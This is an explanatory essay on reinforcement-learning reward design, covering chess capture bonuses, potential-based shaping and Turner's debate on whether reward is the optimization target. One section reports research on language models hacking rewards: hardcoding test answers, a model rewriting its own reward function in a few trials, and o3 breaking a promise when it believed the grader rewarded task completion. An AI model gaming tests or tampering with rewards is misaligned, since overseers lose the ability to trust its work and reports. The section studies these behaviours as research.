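- *Transitivity*: a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
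- *Independence*: a designer who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Temporal γ-indifference*: adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which may depend on the step.

The first four conditions come from the theory of utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. They are enough to give every history a number, its utility, and the reward for a step could then be the amount by which it raises that number. But such a reward might depend on everything that had happened so far. The fifth condition removes this dependence by ensuring that

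utility of a history = reward for its first step + γ × utility of the rest.

This is the same relation that holds between successive returns, except that here γ can vary from step to step.

Chess meets all five conditions if the designer cares only about the result. Continuity also shows that a designer who follows the maxim and rewards the goal still has to decide how good a draw is, as part of deciding what the goal is. The natural rewards of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw make a certain draw exactly as good as an even chance of winning or losing. A designer who thinks a draw is as good as a 75% chance of winning and a 25% chance of losing should give a draw a reward of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 instead.

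Other goals break one of the conditions. Someone who thinks justice and mercy can't be compared has incomplete preferences. Goals with a limit attached can violate independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with a small example. In a similar case with invented numbers, a taxi company wants the fastest service it can get, as long as its average safety margin is not below zero.

| Plan | Speed | Safety margin |
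|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | +1 |

The company prefers A to B, because B breaks the safety rule. But a coin toss between B and C is allowed, because its average margin is 0, and its average speed is 1. A coin toss between A and C has an average speed of only 0.5, so the company prefers the gamble that includes B. No single reward can express both preferences.

Attitudes to risk cause a different problem. Suppose an agent receives 0 or 1 point at random, then chooses whether to take one more. A designer who strongly dislikes variation wants the agent to take the point only if it received none, so that the total is always 1. The right choice depends on an earlier event, so a Markov reward fails unless the state records that event. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express tasks with several objectives,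 tasks that involve risk, and *modal* tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does.

A single reward can sometimes represent several aims. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) criticizes the reward hypothesis but accepts that a fixed formula can combine several drives into one number. A taxi company willing to give up a certain amount of safety for a certain gain in speed can put that exchange rate into the reward. The difficulty arises when the company will not accept any fixed rate.

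The reward hypothesis is therefore false as a claim about all goals, unless "goals" means only preferences that meet the five conditions. Winning at chess meets them, so these limits don't affect the chess example.

### Does the agent maximize its reward?

Sutton and Barto state without qualification that the agent "always learns to maximize its reward". Elsewhere in the book they are more careful, explaining that the agent is always trying to increase its reward but may never reach the maximum. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) quotes this second passage.

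Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, rejected even the weaker claim in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. He named Sutton and Barto among those who held the mistaken view, and admitted that he had believed it himself during his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory.

Turner argued that training does not generally produce *reward optimizers*, his term for agents that reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. His reason is that a reward only strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. The robot's computations at those moments are mostly about trash, so training makes it better at finding trash and more inclined to put it away. If the robot later works out that the button produces the reward, it still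 has no reason to seize the button, because it has never acted for the sake of reward.

Turner answered two obvious replies. The first is that mathematicians have proved that some learning methods end up with the policy with the highest return. He responded that the proofs' conditions don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. The second is that training selects agents that collect a lot of reward. Turner pointed out that evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people don't make that their main aim. If an agent is rewarded for reaching a goal that happens to be the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects.

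Turner limited the argument to *model-free policy gradient* methods. These adjust the policy directly, so that actions followed by high reward become more likely, and they don't plan ahead with a model of the environment. He accepted that an agent that chose every action by searching for the highest possible reward would be a reward optimizer. But he did not expect this of a program that searches ahead and uses a neural network to score the positions it reaches, as many game-playing programs do.

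Critics thought this left out too much. The discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of algorithms.

Part of the disagreement is about whether the goal belongs to the learning algorithm or to the policy it trains. A learning algorithm can adjust a policy toward higher reward while the policy pursues something else, such as tidiness. *Two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction between the states an agent tries to bring about and the measure of success that shapes it. Once training ends, the agent goes on acting, but that measure no longer changes it. Sutton and Barto's sentence is about learning, so it is easier to defend as a claim about the algorithm than about the policy.

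#### Evidence from language models

Language models have since provided some evidence. Many are now trained with reinforcement learning after learning from large amounts of text, and some cheat, for example by writing code that contains the expected answers to a test instead of solving the problem. In a later essay, Turner argued that this does not refute him, because *specification gaming*, which means finding an unintended way to earn the reward, differs from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake.

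As evidence, Turner cited an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step toward rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner acknowledged that the experiment tests only tampering, and that a model could pursue reward in other ways.

Turner also withdrew one of his arguments. In 2022 he thought an agent was unlikely to learn to seek reward early in training, because it would not yet know what reward was. But a language model is trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen any thoughts it has about reward. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce them by itself.

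Some readers doubted that his distinction mattered. In the comments on *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, one argued that specification gaming is practically equivalent to reward optimization, except in the rare case where a system can overwrite the reward directly. Another replied that a true reward optimizer would need different precautions, such as more protection for the reward function.

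Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested the question more directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a period of reinforcement learning without safety training, and trained copies of each version on invented documents. In one set of documents, the program grading the model rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise.

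| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's behavior depended far more on what it believed the grader would reward. Højmark and colleagues found the same upward trend in coding style when they averaged 14 tests, although its strength varied among them.

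These results are hard to reconcile with Turner's trash example, in which thoughts of reward play almost no part. They don't show that the model valued reward for its own sake. It may have sought the grader's approval as a means to something else, and it had no chance in the experiment to change the reward signal.

#### What this means for the chess agent

The warning about captures applies whether an agent becomes fond of taking pieces or takes them only to earn points. If trained with a bonus for captures, both kinds of agent will take pieces even when this loses them the game. They would behave differently only in unusual situations, for instance if they could edit the score. The warning assumes only that training tends to move an agent toward policies with a higher return.

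Turner's view is a stronger objection to the maxim's description of reward as a way to communicate what the designer wants. He thinks a reward should reinforce the right computations at the right times, and should not represent a goal at all. A designer who agrees might reward captures for a while to build a useful habit, and would judge the reward by the agent it produced. Rewarding only the result of the game would then be one possible training plan, with no special reason to consider it the correct one.

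### When does a bonus for captures backfire?

Suppose a designer gives a chess agent the natural rewards plus a bonus of λ (lambda) for each point of material it captures. On the usual scale, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The opponent starts with 8 + 12 + 10 + 9 = 39 points, not counting the king. With no discounting,

return = result + λ × points captured.

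Suppose a win earns 1, a loss earns −1, and each point of captured material earns λ. An agent that wins quickly after capturing 3 points gets 1 + 3λ, and one that loses after capturing 30 gets −1 + 30λ. The loss earns more when 27λ is greater than 2, which means λ is above about 0.074. A designer who set λ at 0.1, making a pawn worth a tenth of a win, would give the losing agent 2.0 and the winning agent 1.3.

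A player can plausibly capture 30 points and still lose. If the players trade off all their knights, bishops, rooks and queens, each has captured 31 points, and one of them may still lose the endgame. An agent rewarded for captures could trade pieces whenever possible.

#### Smaller bonuses

The designer could make λ smaller. The lowest possible reward for a win is 1, when the agent captures nothing, and the highest for a loss is −1 + 39λ, when it captures all 39 points. As long as λ is below 2/39, or about 0.051, no loss can earn more than a win. This limit is slightly stricter than necessary, since an opponent with only a king left can't give checkmate.

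But this safe limit holds only if no pawns are promoted. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board usually becomes a queen, so the agent could let an opponent's pawn through and then capture a piece worth 9 points instead of 1. If all eight pawns became queens, the opponent's pieces would be worth 103 points, and the safe limit would fall to about 0.019. A designer who didn't think of promotion would have based λ on the wrong total.

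Even a bonus that keeps every win above every loss can make the agent win less often. An agent compares policies by their average return, and a policy can make up for some lost games with extra captures. Consider two policies that never draw:

- The first wins 65% of its games, loses 35% and captures 20 points on average. At λ = 0.03, its return is 0.65 − 0.35 + 0.60 = 0.90.
- The second wins 55%, loses 45% and captures 30 points. Its return is 0.55 − 0.45 + 0.90 = 1.00.

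The agent does better with the policy that wins less often, even though λ is well below 0.051. The table shows how the comparisons change with the size of the bonus.

| λ | Win, 3 points captured | Loss, 30 points captured | Policy that wins 65% | Policy that wins 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 1.03 | −0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.02 | 1.06 | −0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
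| 0.03 | 1.09 | −0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.08 | 1.24 | 1.40 | 1.90 | 2.50 |

The two policies tie at λ = 0.02. Turning a loss into a win adds 2 to the return, so one captured point is worth as much as an increase of λ/2 in the chance of winning. At λ = 0.03, that is 1.5 percentage points. Ten extra captured points are then worth 15 percentage points, more than the 10 the second policy gives up.

This exchange rate also limits how much the bonus can reduce the chance of winning. Without promotions or draws, the policy with the highest return has a chance of winning at most 39λ/2 below that of the policy that wins most often. At λ = 0.001, that is about 2 percentage points. A very small bonus can therefore still change which policy has the highest return, but it can only slightly reduce how often that policy wins.

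The numbers matter only in relation to one another, so a bonus is "small" only by comparison with the reward for the real goal. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing until it is connected to preferences. If the designer used +10 for a win and −10 for a loss, a loss after 30 points would outscore a win after 3 only if λ exceeded about 0.74.

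#### Other ways to set the bonus

Discounting can make the bonus more harmful, because captures come before the end of the game. If γ = 0.99 and both games end on the agent's fortieth move, the difference between winning and losing shrinks from 2 to about 1.35. If all the captures come on the twentieth move, each point keeps about 83% of its value. The loss with 30 points of captures then earns more than the win with 3 once λ exceeds about 0.061, compared with 0.074 without discounting.

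The designer could also subtract points for the agent's own lost pieces, so that even trades give no reward. This removes the incentive to trade everything, but it discourages sacrifices. If the agent gives up a net 10 points to force checkmate, its reward is 1 − 10λ. If it finishes 10 points ahead but loses, its reward is −1 + 10λ, which is higher than the reward for winning when λ is above 0.1. As before, a smaller λ could still shift the agent toward policies that win less often.

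The limited supply of pieces in chess protects the designer by capping the total bonus an agent can earn from captures. Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner, by contrast, can dump the same dirt and collect it again forever. If a task like that has no discounting and no time limit, even a tiny bonus eventually adds up to more than any fixed reward for the real goal.

### Does the conclusion follow?

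The arithmetic confirms the point of Sutton and Barto's thought experiment, that a bonus can change which policy is best. But it doesn't establish their much broader conclusion that the agent should be rewarded *only* for winning, because one harmful bonus doesn't show that every bonus is harmful.

Some bonuses leave the best policy unchanged. If the policy that wins most often also captures the most pieces, a bonus for captures only increases its lead. In the example above, any λ below 0.02 leaves the 65% policy ahead of the 55% policy. Some supplementary rewards provably never change which policies are best.

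The larger gap is that the example compares policies as if the agent could simply choose among them, when in practice it has to learn them. Suppose that with a reward only for the result, an agent rarely wins during training and ends up with a policy that wins 5% of its games. With a bonus of λ = 0.03, it learns the policy that wins 55%. The bonus makes that policy score higher than one that wins 65%, as the maxim warns. But if the agent would never have found the 65% policy without the bonus, the designer is still much better off, because the average return from results alone has risen from −0.90 to 0.10.

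Abel and colleagues separate the same two questions. Following earlier work by Jonathan Sorg, they note that a reward can define the task and can also leave "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn it. They proved results only about the first role and left the second for later research.

One of their experiments does involve learning. They used a four-by-three grid with a goal and a fire, where the agent slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. They compared the usual reward, +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the fire, with one calculated from two acceptable policies, both very cautious near the fire. Over 50 runs, agents with the calculated reward quickly learned one of these policies. Agents with the usual reward came close but settled on slightly different behavior, which scored higher under that reward.

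Abel and colleagues expected the calculated reward to speed up learning because it contained much more information about how to act. They measured success by how closely the agent matched the policies they had used to build that reward, so the comparison favored it from the start. The comparison doesn't show that agents trained with the calculated reward reached the goal more often or avoided the fire better. But it does show that a reward can teach an agent how to act without misleading it, provided the designer already knows which policies are acceptable. Someone designing a reward for chess rarely knows this, and a bonus for captures is a much cruder guide than the calculated reward.

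## Where should knowledge of how to do the task go instead?

In a footnote to their advice, Sutton and Barto recommend putting task knowledge in the agent's initial policy or initial value function. Suppose a chess agent's designer believes that winning a rook usually helps. The designer can give the agent an initial policy that favors taking rooks, or an initial value function that assigns a higher expected return to positions in which it is a rook ahead, and doesn't have to reward it for taking rooks.

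Suppose the designer puts this knowledge in the initial policy. Whenever the agent can take an undefended piece, it does so 60% of the time, and otherwise it moves at random. This may be enough to win some games against a weak opponent, so the agent soon has rewards to learn from. If some captures turn out to lose games, the agent learns to make them less often. It earns nothing for the captures themselves, so the reward doesn't reinforce the habit once it stops helping.

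### Teaching and advice

Sutton and Barto's notes to Section 17.4 of the second edition list the three works from their 1998 footnote, and a 1992 paper by Clouse and Utgoff, as early efforts to bring advice and teaching into reinforcement learning. These methods mostly help an agent while it is learning, so they are closer to the "influences" in the footnote's original wording than to a starting policy or value function.

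#### Lin's taught lessons

The earliest of the three is Lin's *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1992). Lin simulated a 25-by-25 grid with obstacles, 15 pieces of food and four enemies that tended to chase the agent. The agent saw only its surroundings. It had to collect food and avoid the enemies, and each move used energy that only food could replace.

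A teacher controlled the agent through one complete attempt at the task, and the program recorded every state, action and reward as a lesson. The agent later replayed the lesson through its usual learning method, as if it were the agent's own experience. The teacher added no reward for copying. The lesson only showed the agent a route to rewards that the environment already offered.

The agent could therefore learn from an imperfect teacher. If a demonstrated action led to a state that the agent had come to rate as bad, the agent became less likely to take that action. Lin contrasted this with supervised learning, in which the agent imitates the teacher and needs an expert to learn the best strategy. He also pointed out that the best action for a person may not be the best for a robot, because the robot's sensors may miss information the person uses.

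Lin recorded two lessons himself, collecting all the food in both. He then compared agents that replayed these lessons and their own past experience with agents that replayed only their own experience. Each agent trained on 300 random worlds, and Lin tested it on 50 others. He ran seven such experiments under each of two conditions:

- In the first, the agent could apply what it learned about moving north to the other three directions, by rotating its view of the world. The lessons made almost no difference.
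- In the second, the agent had to learn about each direction separately. The lessons noticeably sped up learning, but the agents with and without them ended up at about the same level.

Lin thought the lessons had little to add in the first condition because the task was already fairly easy. It was easy partly because he had built knowledge of the task's symmetry into the agent's representation of its actions. Like the lessons, this representation provides task knowledge without changing the reward.

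Teaching mattered far more in another task that Lin described, in which a robot had to dock with a battery charger by driving into it to make a tight connection. Without a teacher, the robot quickly learned to avoid obstacles, so it never hit the charger and never learned to dock. After one lesson it could learn the task, and after four it learned rapidly. A few demonstrations solved the problem without an added reward for approaching the charger, which a designer might otherwise have tried. Lin's earlier work, *Programming Robots Using Reinforcement Learning and Teaching*, gives safety as another reason to teach, because trial and error can be dangerous for a robot.

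Lin was less strict about rewards than the footnote might suggest. His agent received −1 for dying and 0.4 for each piece of food. The maxim allows the food reward because collecting food was one of the agent's goals. But Lin included it partly to speed up learning. He expected the agent to learn to find food even without this reward, since it needed food to survive. He chose 0.4 by trying a few values on one of his agents. He acknowledged that maximizing the discounted sum of these rewards was not quite the same as collecting as much food as possible, but thought the two were unlikely to differ much.

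#### Advice in a programming language

Lin's teacher had to perform the task. In *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1994), an observer instead watches the agent and occasionally gives it advice, written as a short program with if-then rules and loops. An invented example is "if an enemy is close on the left and the way right is clear, move right".

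Maclin and Shavlik's agent used a neural network to estimate the return from each action. They translated the advice into additional parts of this network, so the rule immediately affected the estimates. The agent then kept learning from its rewards, which refined the advice along with the rest of the network. If moving right often led to a dead end, the estimate for that action could fall.

They reported statistically significant gains in reward, whether the advice came early or late in training. In a longer account, *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, they specified that the gains came from good advice, that more advice later could bring further gains, and that their method did better than a naive way of using the same advice. These results support the claim that a designer can supply useful knowledge outside the reward. They don't show how well an agent recovers from bad advice,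 where the difference from a fixed reward should matter most.

#### Trainers and supervisors

The third work is Jeffery Clouse's dissertation, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (1996), written at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where Barto taught. It combined two approaches that researchers had developed separately for tasks with many steps, such as solving problems and controlling machines. In Clouse's method, a trainer suggests actions to the agent. A suggestion can change what the agent tries, and so what it experiences, without changing the reward for the task.

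Barto later worked on a similar idea with Rosenstein. In *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture* (2002), they added a supervisor to a learner with separate parts for choosing actions and predicting returns, to make knowledge of the task part of the learning method. In *Reinforcement Learning With Supervision by a Stable Controller*, the supervisor was an existing controller that ran alongside the learner, showed it favorable actions and protected it. They considered reinforcement learning alone impractical for many control problems. Even with knowledge of how to do the task kept out of the reward, the agent did not have to discover everything for itself.

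### An initial guess that learning can correct

In the second edition, Sutton and Barto give a formula for putting task knowledge in the value function. It is equation 17.10:

v̂(s,w) = wᵀx(s) + v0(s)

The left side, v̂(s,w), is the agent's estimate of the value of state s. On the right, x(s) is a list of *features*, numbers that describe the state, and w is a list of weights, one for each feature. To compute wᵀx(s), the agent multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the results, as Samuel's checkers program did. The last term, v0(s), is the designer's guess at the highest return the agent could expect from that state.

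Learning changes only the weights. If they all start at zero, the first term is zero and the agent's initial estimate is v0(s). As the weights change, the first term corrects this initial guess.

For example, suppose the designer of a chess agent guesses that each point of material lead is worth 0.05, so being a rook ahead is worth 0.25. One of the features is 1 when the agent's king is exposed and 0 otherwise. An opponent has been offering rooks as bait to expose the king, and the average result after taking the bait is −0.3. For simplicity, assume that the agent meets no other positions with an exposed king and that the other features are zero.

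After each game, the agent can update the weight for this feature as follows:

new weight = old weight + step size × (result − estimate) × feature.

With a step size of 0.1, the first lost game changes the weight from 0 to 0.1 × (−1 − 0.25) = −0.125, which lowers the estimate for such positions from 0.25 to 0.125. Over many games the weight settles around −0.55, giving the correct estimate of 0.25 − 0.55 = −0.3. The agent then stops taking the offered rook if it has a better move, but it still values a rook when its king is safe.

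Experience could not correct a reward of 0.25 for each captured rook in this way, because the reward defines what is being predicted.

The correction works only as well as the features allow. If no feature distinguished the bait from a safe capture, the agent would have to give both the same estimate whenever the material lead was the same. Sutton and Barto note that the features determine the quality of the final solution, with or without a guess. This is exactly true if the features can represent the guess. Otherwise, a good guess may improve the final estimates by supplying a pattern that the features can't represent, and a bad one may leave an error that they can't remove.

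Sutton and Barto also warn that an initial guess is "not guaranteed to always accelerate learning", even though designers can use one with any kind of value function. The agent usually corrects a guess that is too high, because it goes to the overrated state and finds it worse than predicted. A guess that is too low can last much longer. If it makes a good move look bad, the agent may hardly ever try that move and so never correct the guess. Some random exploration helps, but the agent may still learn more slowly than with no guess.

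### Piece values learned from results

Chess programs have long contained estimates of what each piece is worth. Beal and Smith showed in 1997 that a program can learn these estimates as predictions of a game's result. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, who were developing essentially the same method at the same time, describe this work in *Learning To Play Chess Using Temporal Differences* (2001).

Beal and Smith's program scored a position only by its material, with a weight for each type of piece. It played against itself, choosing some moves at random. The learning method works in steps:

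1. The program searches ahead, assuming that both sides will choose their best moves, and scores the position at the end of the expected line of play.
2. It does the same at the next position in the game and compares the two scores.
3. It adjusts the piece weights to bring the earlier score closer to the later one.
4. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of the later score.

The last step connects the weights to winning and losing. If the side with an extra rook usually wins, the weight for a rook rises, though the program never receives a reward for capturing one. Samuel's program lacked this connection, so he had to fix the weight for piece advantage in advance.

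Beal and Smith tested whether the weights would become at least as sensible as the usual scale, from 1 for a pawn to 9 for a queen. According to Baxter and colleagues, the weights did so in about 2,000 games. Unlike Baxter and colleagues, Beal and Smith did not measure the program against outside opponents, so their experiment shows that an agent can learn from results that a subgoal is useful, but not that this is the best way to build a strong player.

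Baxter and colleagues followed the footnote's recommendation more closely with their own program, KnightCap. They gave it initial values for the pieces (1 for a pawn, 4 for a knight or bishop, 6 for a rook and 12 for a queen) and set everything else in its scoring formula to zero. It learned from wins, draws and losses against people and programs on an internet chess server. Over 308 games in three days, its rating rose from about 1650, the level of a reasonable club player, to 2150, which Baxter and colleagues compared to a human master.

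The 500-point rise measures only what learning added to the initial guess. Baxter and colleagues thought KnightCap succeeded mainly because it played varied opponents online instead of itself. Still, the designers told the program roughly what each piece was worth without rewarding it for captures, and learning could then adjust those values. They fixed the pawn's value at 1 to make the other weights easy to read. When they let it vary too, it fell by less than 7% over 1,764 games, so that part of the guess needed little correction.

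### Ready-made actions and reflexes

Elsewhere in the book, Sutton and Barto describe two more ways to build in knowledge, though not as alternatives to rewarding subgoals. One is to give the agent *options*, courses of action that may last many steps and have their own rule for stopping. For example, a cleaning robot might have an option that takes it to its charger. Matarić's ready-made behaviors for her puck-collecting robots had a similar purpose.

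A poor set of options can make an agent worse at its task, but it can't give the agent a different goal. If the agent can still choose every basic action, a standard planning method leads to the same optimal policy as it would without options. Restricting the agent to a few options can make planning much faster, because there are fewer choices and each can cover many steps, but the result is only the best policy those options allow.

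The other way is to attach a fixed response to a learned prediction. A cleaning robot could learn to predict whether its battery will run out before it gets back to the charger, and its designer could make it turn back whenever the prediction is above zero. The right moment to turn back depends on the size of the house and the age of the battery, which the designer doesn't know but the robot can learn. But learning doesn't change the response, so the designer needs to be confident that turning back is right.

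### Rewards that cancel out

Some supplementary rewards can convey knowledge of how to do a task without changing which policies are best. One such method is *potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. Sutton and Barto mention it in their notes and warn readers not to confuse it with Skinner's staged shaping.

The designer first gives every state a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which is usually higher for more promising states. Each time the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives a supplementary reward of

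F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains reward when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses reward when it goes back. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding F leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever the environment and the original reward. They also proved that any other kind of supplementary reward that depends on the agent's transitions makes the wrong policies optimal for some environment and original reward.

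#### Why the terms cancel

The main result follows from adding up the supplementary rewards. Suppose the agent passes through states s0, s1, s2 and so on. With discounting, the supplementary rewards add up to

[γΦ(s1) − Φ(s0)] + γ[γΦ(s2) − Φ(s1)] + γ²[γΦ(s3) − Φ(s2)] + ...

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s1) and the second contributes −γΦ(s1), so they cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s2), γ³Φ(s3) and every later term except the last. If the episode ends after T steps, what remains is

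γᵀΦ(final state) − Φ(s0),

where γᵀ means γ to the power T. The designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, which removes the first term. In a task without end, the first term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits. In both cases,

return with shaping = original return − Φ(s0).

The agent can't change Φ(s0), because it is already in state s0 when it chooses what to do. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's expected return from s0 by the same amount, so the ranking of the policies stays the same.

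#### A corridor with four states

An agent in a corridor with states 0, 1, 2 and 3 can step left or right. Stepping left in state 0 leaves it where it is. Reaching state 3 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other steps give a reward of 0, and the discount factor is γ = 0.9.

A designer who wants to encourage progress might add a bonus of 0.5 each time the agent arrives in state 2. From state 2, finishing at once is worth 1. But the agent could also step back to state 1 and return for another bonus. If it does this forever, the value V of being in state 2 satisfies

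V = 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.9V) = 0.45 + 0.81V,

so V = 0.45/0.19, or about 2.37. The best policy is now to walk back and forth and never reach the goal. In this corridor, the bonus has to be below 0.19/0.9, or about 0.21, for finishing to be the better choice.

The designer can reward progress safely by setting Φ(2) to 0.5 and the other potentials to zero. Arriving in state 2 from state 1 then adds 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, but leaving state 2 subtracts 0.5, whichever way the agent goes. From state 2, walking back and forth forever is worth −0.5 and finishing is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so finishing is better by 1, as it was without any bonus.

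The best potentials are the optimal state values, which are 0.81 for state 0, 0.9 for state 1, 1 for state 2, and 0 for state 3, where the episode ends. The table shows the total reward for each step under all four schemes and the value of two policies from state 2.

| | Goal reward only | Bonus of 0.5 for arriving in state 2 | Φ(2) = 0.5, others 0 | Φ = optimal values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
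| Step from 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Step from 2 to 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Step back from 2 to 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.19 |
| Step back from 1 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.171 |
| Finish at once from 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Walk back and forth forever from 2 | 0 | 2.37 | −0.5 | −1 |

With the optimal values as potentials, every correct step earns 0 and every step back earns less. For example, stepping from state 1 to state 0 earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. The agent can recognize a mistake immediately, even if it considers only the next reward. Barto's adaptive critic uses the same calculation to judge an action, except that here the designer supplies the predictions instead of the agent learning them.

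A designer who knew the optimal values would not need learning, so in practice Φ is a guess. A bad guess can't change the goal, but it can slow learning. Suppose the designer of the corridor sets Φ(0) to 1 and the rest to zero. Stepping right from state 0 then gives a reward of −1, while bumping into the wall gives −0.1. An untrained agent will at first prefer the wall. Walking to the goal is still the better policy, with a return of −0.19 compared with −1 for staying at the wall forever, but the agent has to learn this despite misleading early rewards.

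#### The capture bonus with repayment

The same method works for the capture bonus in chess. With γ = 1, let the potential be λ times the points the agent has captured so far. Capturing a rook raises the potential by 5λ, so the agent receives 5λ, just as it would from an ordinary bonus. But when the game ends, the potential drops to zero, and the agent receives a negative reward that cancels all its capture bonuses.

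At λ = 0.1, without repayment, a loss with 30 captured points earned 2.0 and a win with 3 captured points earned only 1.3. With repayment, the loss earns 3.0 − 1 − 3.0 = −1 and the win earns 0.3 + 1 − 0.3 = 1. The agent still gets early feedback for captures, but it can no longer make up for a defeat by taking pieces. Without discounting, the repayment at the end is the only difference between the harmful bonus and the harmless one. A designer who forgets to set the final potential to zero restores the harmful bonus.

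### Is this different from an initial guess?

Eric Wiewiora proved in 2003 that potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting the agent with different value estimates. Sutton and Barto cite this result in their notes and describe the initial guess in equation 17.10 as simpler than shaping.

The reason is visible in a single learning step. Imagine two agents that use Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the return from taking action a in state s. The first agent receives the shaping reward, and its estimates start at zero. The second receives only the original reward, but all its estimates for state s start at Φ(s). After each action, an agent changes its estimate in proportion to the error

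reward + γ × best estimate in the next state − current estimate.

The first agent's reward includes an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The second agent gets no extra reward, but its best estimate in the next state is higher by Φ(s′) and its current estimate is higher by Φ(s), which also adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the error. If both agents have the same experience, their errors are equal and they change their estimates by the same amount, so the second agent's estimates stay Φ(s) above the first agent's throughout learning.

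In the corridor with optimal values as potentials, suppose both agents step from state 1 back to state 0 and use a step size of 0.5. The first agent's estimate goes from 0 to 0.5 × (−0.171) = −0.0855. The second agent's error is 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9, which is also −0.171, so its estimate goes from 0.9 to 0.8145, and the gap between the two estimates is still 0.9.

The agents will also behave in the same way, because Φ(s) raises the estimates for all actions in a state equally and leaves the differences between them unchanged. This argument depends on several conditions:

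- The potential depends only on the state, stays fixed during learning and is zero in final states.
- Both agents use the same step sizes and a learning rule of this type, which compares an estimate with the next reward plus the discounted estimate that follows.
- They choose actions according to the differences between estimates. Taking the action with the highest estimate meets this condition, as does doing so most of the time and acting randomly otherwise. Choosing actions in proportion to their estimates does not.
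- Each agent stores a separate estimate for every state and action, or adds the guess as a separate fixed term, as in equation 17.10. If the designer instead trains a neural network to approximate Φ before learning begins, the two agents may diverge, because they start with different weights and the same experience can change their networks differently.

The result supports Sutton and Barto's advice about where to put knowledge. When these conditions hold, a designer who follows the maxim loses nothing by avoiding potential-based shaping, since starting the value function with the same guess produces the same learning. The result also means that such shaping, like an initial guess, can direct the agent only until experience has corrected the estimates.

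The equivalence also means the maxim is too strict if read literally. A potential can contain a lot of knowledge about how to reach the goal, and the designer can put that knowledge in the reward without changing which policies are best. Putting knowledge in the reward is harmful only when the agent can keep what it earns for a subgoal, as with the bonuses for captures and for arriving in state 2.

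A designer may also have practical reasons to put the knowledge in the reward. Someone who can change the environment but not the agent's program can't set the initial values, and some agents, such as those that use a simple policy gradient method, have no value function. For agents without a value function, potential-based shaping lowers the return after each action by Φ(s), where s is the state in which the agent acted. Because Φ(s) depends only on the state, the average change in the policy stays the same, and a well-chosen Φ makes the individual changes less erratic. A designer with access to the learning program could subtract Φ(s) there instead and leave the reward alone.

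## What exceptions and warnings did the authors attach?

Sutton and Barto state the maxim without exceptions, but some of the rewards in the same chapter seem to break it. In Section 17.4 of the second edition, they recommend one way of changing the reward to help an agent learn, and they report experiments in which an agent served its designer better when its goal differed from the designer's.

### Do the book's own examples follow the maxim?

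*Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot arm that receives +1 for each object it places and a penalty for jerky motion. The penalty is the most likely breach of the maxim, but Sutton and Barto suppose that the designer wants movements that are "fast and smooth", which makes smoothness part of the goal.

Whether a penalty for jerky motion fits the maxim depends on why the designer adds it. If the designer dislikes jerkiness only because a jerky arm tends to drop things, the penalty encodes knowledge about how to do the task. It is also unnecessary, because an arm that drops an object already misses the +1 reward.

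A penalty on jerkiness can do harm when the designer cares only about how many objects are placed. Suppose a fast motion places 10 objects a minute with a total jerkiness of 20, and a smooth one places 8 with a jerkiness of 4. With a reward of 1 per object and a penalty of 0.2 per unit of jerkiness, the fast motion earns 10 − 4 = 6 and the smooth one earns 8 − 0.8 = 7.2. The reward therefore favors the smooth motion, even though it places two fewer objects a minute.

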